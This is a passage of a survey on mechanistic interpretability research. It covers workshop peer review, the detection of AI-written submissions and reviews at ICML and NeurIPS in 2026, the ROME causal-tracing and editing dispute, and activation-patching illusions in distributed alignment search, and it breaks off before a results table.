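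But having written a paper is a low bar for reviewers. A student could meet it with a single unreviewed preprint, and may have learned the subject from the same tutorials as the authors. A reviewer with the gaps in knowledge that language-processing researchers had complained about could approve a paper that repeated old research. Inviting Wiegreffe onto the committee helps only when an organizer looks closely at an individual paper.

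Specialists may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. For example, reviewers who all use sparse autoencoders might ask whether the authors trained theirs well, but not whether it was the right tool.

The field is so small that the same people also tend to fill several roles. In 2024, Nanda helped organize the workshop and coauthored the refusal paper presented there, while David Bau gave the opening talk and coauthored the board-game paper that received an honorable mention. Neither case is evidence of favoritism. Conferences keep people away from decisions on their own papers, but a reviewer can still have a general interest in the success of a method that both reviewer and author use.

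A specialist pool is probably better than a general one at catching technical errors but worse at questioning a paper's premises. A mixed panel, with perhaps two people who use the method and one careful reader from elsewhere in machine learning, would do both. No public experiment has compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same interpretability papers, in the way NeurIPS compared two committees. It is somewhat reassuring that the workshop gave a prize to a paper whose argument applies to most of the patching experiments the workshop's reviewers had likely run.

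### Other workshops

Interpretability researchers had several other places to meet by 2025. ICML hosted a workshop on practical uses of interpretability that July, where Kim and Schwettmann also spoke, according to the ICML program. NeurIPS held another workshop, CogInterp, on the same day as the San Diego workshop. Its organizers wanted to apply theories and experiments from cognitive science to neural networks. These events give authors more choice, but they draw on many of the same reviewers and speakers.

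Computer vision researchers set up their own workshop at CVPR, the leading conference in their field. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, the organizers argued that existing interpretability workshops were mostly about language models and that vision researchers were falling behind. They planned to include a practical tutorial for newcomers and said they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. The Circuits thread had begun with an image-recognition network, but within five years interest in language models had become so dominant that people studying images felt they needed a separate venue.

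The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI, is a regional meeting with no parent conference. Its 2024 schedule lists short talks, two panels and 21 posters (NEMI, 2024). Yonatan Belinkov and Byron Wallace, who both come from natural language processing, were on one of the panels. One poster applied hypothesis tests to a method for finding circuits automatically, and another argued that some features in language models are not simple directions. NEMI held its second meeting at Northeastern University in Boston on August 22, 2025 (NEMI, 2025), the day submissions for the San Diego workshop were due.

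*NEMI 2025 Notes* (2025) describes what one presenter gained from that meeting. The presenter had developed a way to find the first error in a model's written reasoning by checking how the chance of a correct answer changes from one sentence to the next. At the poster session, the presenter met Eric Bigelow, whose team at Harvard had done closely related work on individual tokens and found that punctuation marks, such as an opening parenthesis, were often turning points. The two sets of results could not be compared directly because one covered sentences and the other tokens. After meeting Bigelow and talking at length with researchers from Goodfire, the presenter came away thinking that the project was impractical because the structure of the written reasoning was as messy as the network's weights. A formal reviewer could have pointed out the related work, but would have been less likely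 to help the presenter reach that conclusion in an afternoon.

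## The 2026 workshop and AI-generated submissions

The third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place in Seoul in July 2026, at the end of ICML. It received 801 submissions, two and a half times as many as the San Diego workshop seven months earlier. The program chairs thought a noticeable share of them looked like low-effort work by an AI system.

The workshop first had to win a place at ICML, which had room for 44 workshops and received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). The workshop chairs, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, made every decision without outside reviewers. They eliminated any proposal with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, which left about 70. They thought all of these would have made great workshops, so they compared proposals on similar topics and made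 the last cuts partly on personal taste. They also had to decide whether to let the same organizers return for a second or third year or give a new group a chance at the same topic.

*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) lists a May 8 deadline for papers and a June 12 date for decisions. NeurIPS recommends three reviews per paper and three papers per reviewer. At those rates, the organizers would have needed about 2,400 reviews from at least 801 people in five weeks.

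### Two acceptance rates

Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, put the workshop's acceptance rate at about 25% and compared it with 26.6% for the main conference. Another researcher recalled an official figure of 44% for the workshop. The main conference figure is right, since ICML (2026) reports 6,552 acceptances from 24,661 submissions.

The workshop's two reported acceptance rates, 25% and 44%, are probably both right. ICML gave the workshop roughly 200 poster slots at the venue, or about 25% of the 801 submissions. The area chairs judged more papers than that good enough, so the organizers accepted the extra ones as virtual posters. A rate of 44% implies about 350 accepted papers, of which about 150 would have been virtual.

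The 44% figure is a better measure of the reviewers' standards, because the 25% figure mostly reflects the size of the room. By the 44% figure, the workshop was stricter than in 2024, when it accepted 65%, but still much easier to get into than the main conference. Even this comparison is shaky, because an acceptance rate also falls when more weak papers are submitted. Suppose a workshop accepts 350 of 600 papers, or 58%. If it also receives 200 hopeless papers and rejects them all, its rate drops to 44% with no change in standards.

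### The argument over a separate conference

Biderman's comparison led to an argument over whether mechanistic interpretability needs its own conference. The most obvious reason for one is the workshop's size. Submissions have more than doubled with each edition, and two more doublings would bring them to about 3,200, close to the size of ICLR in 2022.

A workshop is also an insecure venue for a field, because its organizers have to reapply each time. The NeurIPS list for December 2026 includes no general workshop on mechanistic interpretability, either because nobody proposed one or because the conference rejected it. It does include two narrower workshops. "Interpretability as a Science", in Sydney, is about rigorous foundations for understanding language models, and "Interpretability for Discovery", in Atlanta, is about finding new knowledge inside AI models.

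But a conference would need far more work from reviewers, who would have to read rebuttals and discuss papers as well as write a first review. The workshop already recruits volunteers who may have written only one paper. A separate conference could also cut the field off from useful criticism. Many of the complaints from language-processing researchers were essentially that mechanistic researchers talk mainly to each other, which a separate conference would make easier.

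One compromise would be to follow BlackboxNLP, which has remained a workshop while publishing full papers in permanent proceedings. The interpretability workshop could do the same without having to find a venue or build a reputation from scratch.

The 801 submissions are a weak argument for a new conference until people know how many contain research worth reviewing.

### How the program chairs measured AI writing

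The program chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, read hundreds of the abstracts. Although they are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Reviewers complained to them about having to spend time on low-effort AI-generated papers.

The chairs ran every submission and review from the three workshops through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates from the style of a passage whether AI wrote it. Pangram divides a paper into chunks and estimates the probability that AI wrote each one. The chairs flagged chunks with a probability above 0.75, and a paper's AI score was the percentage of its chunks that were flagged. A paper with 10 flagged chunks out of 40 scores 25%, which does not mean that AI wrote a quarter of the words or that there is a 25% chance that AI wrote the paper.

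Before review began, the chairs ran two automated checks, one for abstracts that Pangram rated as heavily AI-generated and one for references that do not exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 papers, or 7% of submissions, only for an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrication of citations, and never for a high AI score alone.

The chairs also looked at who was submitting.

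| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with a single author | about 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author was also first author of another submission | about 6% | 19% |

The number of solo papers rose from about 13 to nearly 200 in 2026, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth. One person was the first author of six submissions. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors both had higher AI scores than average. This is consistent with AI agents letting one person produce papers that used to take a team. But a popular field also attracts students who work alone, and the chairs did not try to separate the effect of AI from ordinary growth.

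AI scores also rose steadily as decisions got worse, and were highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The result for desk rejections is partly circular, since the chairs had used Pangram to find many of the candidates for desk rejection.

The pattern among the reviewed papers is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Reviewers may have recognized weak research, or they may have disliked the prose and marked down papers whose experiments were sound. Perhaps less experienced researchers rely more on AI and would have written weaker papers anyway. The workshop's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because no reviewer saw the same research in both human-written and AI-written versions.

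### The NeurIPS position-paper track

The chairs took their method from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. The track required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100% on Pangram. The track's chairs were surprised and ran the same test on other groups of papers.

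| Papers tested | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, 2026 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% |

The chairs used 2022 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, as a negative control because they resemble position papers and came out before ChatGPT. Pangram should have found no AI writing in them, and none received a high score. AI writing increased sharply in both NeurIPS tracks but was far more common in position papers, perhaps because an argument is easier to generate than a dataset.

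These percentages depend heavily on how the chairs divided the text. Pangram normally analyzes text in windows of about 250 to 350 words and can flag a window when AI wrote only part of it. With windows of about 100 words, the share of position papers that scored 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share at 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. The smaller windows also miss more AI writing. When the chairs tested ten papers that ChatGPT had written, all ten scored 100% with the normal windows, but with the smaller ones none reached 100% and three scored below 90%. The figure of 273 is therefore better evidence of widespread AI writing than of papers written entirely by AI.

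The track used the smaller windows for its decisions. It rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, and ordinarily allowed no appeal. A score of at least 90% was enough by itself for rejection. At lower scores, the chairs also looked for other evidence, such as several solo papers by the same author or a statement that the author had not used AI. For another 123 papers, they gave authors until June 15 to use the saved versions of an online draft to prove that they had developed the content before AI edited it.

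The two venues' rejection rates measure different things. NeurIPS had announced a rule about who could write the text and used the AI score as evidence that authors had broken it. The workshop chairs rejected papers that made no sense or had invented sources, so the gap between 18% and 7% is not evidence that the position papers were worse.

### Writing style and the origin of the research

Pangram's chief executive donated the credits that paid for the workshop study, so independent tests of the program are important. These tests show that it rarely flags text that a person wrote without help. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test in which Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 scientific abstracts. But it also missed between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the abstracts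 that language models had rewritten. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than a high score is that a language model did.

Edited text is harder to classify. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after a language model lightly edited them. It flagged 80% of recent abstracts after the same kind of editing. It missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after another program reworded them to sound human.

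NeurIPS got a more reassuring result. Its chairs asked a language model to edit ten passages from 2022 in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the edits that their rules allowed. With only ten passages, Pangram would still pass all of them about one time in ten if it flagged 20% of such edits. But it would almost never do so if the true rate were 64%, so the two tests must have differed in some important way. The edits may have been different, and NeurIPS used a probability threshold of 0.75 for a flag, while the other test used 0.50.

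Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show who did the research. Pangram would flag a paper written by a model even if a researcher had spent months designing and checking its experiment on a circuit. Researchers could have a model do the writing for this kind of paper, especially if English is not their first language. If an agent chose the question, ran the code and interpreted the results, but a researcher described the work in their own words, the paper would score close to zero.

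A contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog worked out what this means for a conference that rejects papers because of a flag. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, divides authors into three types. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write everything. If the detector catches nearly all AI text and almost never flags human text, the probability that a flagged paper comes from type B is

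P(B | flagged) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C),

where p_B and p_C are the shares of the two types among all authors. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the probability is two thirds.

Whether to reject flagged papers then depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let c_FP be the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of letting through an unacceptable one. Rejection is justified when

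P(B | flagged) > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, the threshold is also two thirds, so the decision could go either way. If type C authors make up 25% instead of 20%, with fewer of type A, the probability falls to 62%, so the conference should not reject papers on the flag alone.

Jessica made up these proportions to illustrate the argument and does not claim to know the real ones. A more accurate detector would not help, because papers by type B and type C authors get the same flag. Someone has to read the paper, as the workshop chairs did before desk-rejecting any. Jessica still thinks that a flood of questionable papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

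The chairs wanted to publish some of the high-scoring abstracts so that readers could judge them, but nearly all the authors they asked refused. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the chairs' account of how bad these papers were.

### AI-written reviews

The chairs found a similar change in the reviews. In 2024 almost every review appeared human-written. In 2026 Pangram flagged at least one chunk as AI-generated in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of them throughout.

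Some of those reviewers may only have used AI to polish their own text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram on conference reviews from 2017 and earlier. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it labeled 3.1% as AI-written after a language model had polished them. It correctly identified 98.3% of the reviews that AI had written without human input.

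At that rate, polishing would explain only about 3 percentage points of the 17% even if every reviewer had done it. It could explain more, because Saha and colleagues found more false flags when the reviewer also uploaded the paper or did not tell the model to keep the content unchanged. The 17% could also include reviewers who wrote down their main points and had AI expand them. Even so, a substantial minority of reviewers probably left most of the writing to AI.

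Specialist reviewers were not much better in this respect than the general pool. Pangram's developers labeled 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, though Saha and colleagues think people probably wrote parts of some of them. The workshop had seemed to offer authors reviewers who had done similar experiments, but authors lose that advantage if the reviewer has a chatbot write the review.

The chairs then compared the scores from AI-written and human-written reviews, leaving out papers and reviews that Pangram could not classify clearly. Heavily AI-generated papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. To control for differences between papers, the chairs also looked at the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. AI-written reviews gave recommendations that were on average 1.38 points higher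 than human-written reviews of the same paper, and they also gave higher scores on all four of the more specific ratings.

The paired comparison is more convincing because it holds the paper constant, although 24 papers is a small sample. It included only heavily AI-generated papers, which also tended to be weak, so it cannot show whether AI-written reviews favor AI prose in particular or are more lenient toward weak papers in general.

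Evidence from the large conferences mostly supports the second explanation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 18,000 ICLR 2026 reviews of papers about language models, AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and human reviews gave 4.13. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) covers more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not those papers were AI-assisted, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. As a result, AI-assisted reviews appeared to favor AI-assisted papers, but this effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for paper quality.

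A controlled experiment suggests that wording also has some effect, at least when AI does the whole review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review ICLR papers. They gave each paper and its AI review to a language model, asked it to rewrite the paper, and submitted the new version to the AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although nobody had done any new research to strengthen the evidence. Because the rewriting model had the first review, it may have addressed particular criticisms as well as changing the style.

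Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers often asked questions that would fit almost any paper. One system used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Such generic questions are a serious weakness for interpretability papers, where a reviewer has to notice when a patching experiment used a bad replacement value or a circuit did no better than a random one.

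They also checked how well scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score about 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% with AI reviews. Part of this gap may arise because most reviews were human, and averaging several scores is more reliable than using one. The area chairs also saw the human scores before making their recommendations, so the test measures agreement with the decision, not whether it was right.

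AI reviews can still be useful. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, which openly supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors. An area chair who knows that a review came from AI can use the errors it finds and ignore its score. This wasn't possible at the workshop when a reviewer passed off AI text as their own opinion.

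Organizers may soon find such reviews earlier. ICLR plans to give its 2027 workshops tools for flagging AI-generated papers, reviews and area chairs' assessments. Workshops that allow AI as a primary author or reviewer should say so in their proposals. The Seoul program chairs do not want to prohibit AI assistance either. They think authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. To encourage this, they suggest naming who wrote rejected papers.

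## The dispute over where language models store facts

Readers can rarely tell from an accepted paper what its reviewers overlooked, but it is easier when other researchers run a test that the paper lacked. NeurIPS accepted both papers in one such exchange. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) traced facts to particular layers of a language model and then rewrote them there. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023), by a different team, found that the tracing results barely predicted where rewriting would work.

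### Tracing one fact

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which of the model's internal values carry that answer. They worked mostly with GPT-2 XL, a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small. Each of its layers contains attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes one position in the text at a time.

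Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise in place of a second sentence. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the sentence and store all its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" as these enter the model. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
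3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one stored value, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of that value is

P("Seattle" with noise and one value restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the values that matter most.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Values just before the prediction had a large effect, as expected. Unexpectedly, so did values in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring a single value there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

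Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

Some cases differed from the average. In "Windows Media Player", for example, "Windows" mattered most, rather than the last token. Restoring the output of one MLP did almost nothing, so the researchers had restored ten neighboring layers at a time. The maps could therefore identify a range of layers but not a single MLP.

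### Rewriting the fact

To test the explanation, the team tried to make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris by changing one MLP. They treated the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key k is the pattern of activity that stands for the Space Needle, and the value v is an output that leads the model to say "Paris". Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

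Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator of Λ is the desired output minus the layer's current output. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the edit inserts the new fact. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is close to zero when k′ has little in common with k. The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and including it minimizes damage to other memories. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

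The researchers found k by averaging the key over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. They found v by searching for an output that made "Paris" likely while leaving the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" about the same.

They then built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to check whether an edit carried over to paraphrases without spreading to similar subjects. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model preferred the new, false answer. The last column shows how often it still preferred the true answer for a similar subject, which the edit should not affect.

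| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. After one ROME edit, the model described Pierre Curie as a physician but did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Several other methods also caused the model to place Millikan in medicine.

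To link tracing to editing, Meng and colleagues also tested ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over best to paraphrases around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

### The missing test

That comparison averaged both the editing and the tracing results over many facts. Suppose editing works best at layer 6 for every fact, while tracing peaks at layer 3 for half of the facts and at layer 9 for the rest. If the peaks are broad, the average tracing curve could be highest near layer 6 and seem to match the editing results, even though tracing did not peak at the best editing layer for any fact. The anonymous ICLR reviewer of the paper on the "Mary" and "John" circuit had objected to averages for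 much the same reason.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, a choice based on averaged tracing results. But for many of the facts, tracing peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

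For each fact and layer, they calculated two numbers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that restoring values around that layer recovered. When they traced the Space Needle sentence, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score one half. The rewrite score measured how far an edit at that layer raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the possible increase:

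rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, and tracing finds that place, edits should work better where tracing is stronger. At layer 6, the correlation between edit success and tracing strength was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where tracing was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain.

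| What the regression knew | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Edited layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A person who knows which layer ROME edited gains almost nothing by also looking at the tracing result for that fact.

Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores this close to the maximum also left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the conclusion does not depend on this one regression. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they changed the model, the dataset or the method of localization.

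They also tried to find a link between where a fact is stored and where to edit it by changing the goal of the edit. Knowing a fact's location might help with erasing or strengthening it, even if it helps little with choosing where to insert a new one.

| Editing problem | Aim, in the Space Needle example |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make the model say "Paris" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the name was noisy |
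| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it say "Seattle" even when the name is noisy |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tests four new editing problems using ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads its change over several layers), and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing almost exactly and has little practical use. Even there, adding the tracing effect to the regression explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in editing success. Always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

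### What the critique refutes

The critique refutes the inference that someone who wants to change a particular fact should trace it and edit the layer where the effect is largest. It also shows that a successful edit at layer 18 is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, because edits succeed at many layers, including ones where tracing finds little. Hase and colleagues list about a dozen earlier studies that had used edits to confirm where a fact was stored.

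The critics confirmed that ROME changes facts reliably, and they suggested that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers over five or ten others. They summed up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. They left the hypothesis for others to test, but noted one reason to doubt it, because reordering a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly.

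The critics also accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Later evidence supports the first point. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from Bau's laboratory, describes an experiment in which Mor Geva and colleagues switched off parts of the model while it processed a subject. Without the MLPs, the rate at which the model recalled the subject's attributes fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% without attention.

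The second paper is less consistent about what its result means. Its introduction rejects the claim that one should edit knowledge where the model stores it, but that conclusion assumes that tracing finds where knowledge is stored. Its discussion makes the more defensible claim that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. In a separate dispute about patching, another team later proved a link between rank-one edits and patches along a single direction.

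### How the two papers fared in review

A draft of the first paper dated June 1, 2022, about two weeks after the NeurIPS deadline, is probably close to what the reviewers read. It already contained the test that averaged over facts. The published version adds a study in which 15 volunteers compared text from edited models. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as text from limited fine-tuning, but found it somewhat less fluent. The published version also expands the limitations, adding that ROME changes one fact at a time and only in one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged.

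Reviewers often ask for changes of this kind, though the authors may have made them without being asked. Neither version compares tracing with editing fact by fact. NeurIPS accepted the paper without that test, whether or not a reviewer asked for it, and the sentence about understanding where and how the model stores facts did not change during review.

The test was feasible in 2022. The researchers could already trace each fact and edit it at each layer, so they needed more computing time but no new method. A more likely obstacle is that hardly anyone doubted the assumption. Even the critics called it reasonable and put "surprising" in their title. Because so many researchers had used edits to confirm locations, a specialist reviewer might have been less likely than an outsider to question the practice.

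NeurIPS seems to have valued the critique highly. It made the paper a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers, while the program lists the original as an ordinary poster. The critique is a counterexample to the complaint that conferences have no room for negative results, but it had the advantage of overturning something many people believed about a well-known method, which made it original as well as negative. A careful study that found a weaker relationship than everyone expected might not have done as well.

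The critique was also public long before it had completed formal review. The critics posted it as a preprint on January 10, 2023, only weeks after the conference where the first paper appeared, and presented it at NeurIPS that December. Anyone who relied on preprints could have known about the problem for most of a year before then.

### The original authors and later work

Meng and Bau do not seem to have published a formal reply, but they discussed the methods and conclusions with the critics, who thank them in the paper. In the course notes from Bau's laboratory, Kowshik and Feucht present the critique alongside the original without contesting it, but they describe it loosely. They write that many edits turned out to be incomplete or to have unintended effects. The critics' main finding was nearly the reverse, that edits worked well even at layers where tracing gave no reason to expect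 it.

Another team later adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at any chosen location, so that a poorly made edit would not count against a good location. In one case where editing seemed to strongly support a location, they found that the best edits at random locations could be just as effective. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposed the same comparison with a null model for circuits, and anyone who offers a successful edit as proof of a location should probably include it.

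The dispute also extends to unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Many recent methods change only the parameters thought to hold that knowledge, in the hope of preserving everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was still unclear how well these methods work, because nobody had thoroughly tested the trade-off between removing the unwanted knowledge and preserving the rest. They ran controlled experiments to examine this trade-off.

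Localization may still help if researchers look for something more specific than a large effect on the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses earlier research on how recall works to identify the components that retrieve and enrich facts about a subject, then changes their weights. The critique does not rule this out, because it tested only tracing and a similar method that sets values to zero, each applied to whole layers. Hase and colleagues thought it unlikely that interpretability would never improve editing.

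More recent survey work sorts claims about where knowledge is stored by the kind of evidence supporting them, and finds much more evidence for some kinds of claim than others. It proposes that authors define "localized" and state which units of the model they examined and how they measured the result.

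## The dispute over patching subspaces

The fact-editing dispute was about whether a successful edit shows where a model stored a fact. A second dispute, which also began in 2023, raised a similar doubt about activation patches that change only one direction in a model's internal values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. ICLR published a shorter version in 2024. By then, some of the researchers who developed the main method for finding these directions had written a reply, and one of them, Atticus Geiger, is also an author of the ICLR paper.

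### Patching one direction

Swapping a component's whole output is often too crude, because one component can carry several pieces of information at once. Many researchers think that models represent each piece as a direction, as the refusal paper did, so they patch only the part of the values that lies along that direction. If h is the list of values in the current run, h′ is the list from another run, and v is a direction of length one, the patched list is

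h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

The component of h along v now comes from the other run, and everything orthogonal to v stays the same. Researchers can also patch several directions at once by replacing the component of h in the subspace they span.

The difficulty is finding v, because a layer has infinitely many directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

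1. The researchers choose a variable that they think the model uses, and collect pairs of prompts that differ in it.
2. They patch a candidate direction from one prompt into the other and measure how close the model comes to the answer it should give if only that variable had changed.
3. They adjust the direction by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, and repeat this over many pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.
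4. They test the final direction on new prompts.

DAS can find structure that ordinary patching misses. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that carried out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly, but only in combinations of neurons. However, DAS trains a direction only for its effect on the output and doesn't check how the patch produces that effect.

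### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x.

Only the third value carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant.

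Now take a second run on an input x′ and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third value alone. The two runs differ by (x′ − x, 0, x′ − x), and the part of this difference along v is (x′ − x)/√2. Multiplying by v adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two values, so the hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output becomes

0 · (x + x′)/2 + 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + 1 · x = x′.

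For example, if x is 1 and x′ is 5, the patch changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v carries the network's copy of the input, although neither patched value normally passes the input on. The first value differs between the two runs but has no weight in the output, and the second has weight but is zero in both runs, so patching either alone would do nothing. Patching v changes the output because it uses the difference in the first value to change the second.

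Makelov and colleagues expected to find the same arrangement in the MLP layers of language models. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values at every token and compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values therefore have no effect on the output, like the first value in the example. The hidden values still contain much of the information that passes through the model, whether or not the MLP uses it. When the researchers used an MLP's hidden values to recover random directions in its input, they explained 71% of the variation on average.

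### The experiment on GPT-2

For a real test, Makelov and colleagues used the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but the original circuit paper found that it contributes little.

The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" both times. If a patch transfers only the position signal, the model should avoid "Mary" and answer "John". The researchers trained one DAS direction on the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested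 both on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

The table shows how much of the score difference between "Mary" and "John" each patch removed, and how often the patch changed which name scored higher. A figure above 100% means "John" scored higher on average after the patch.

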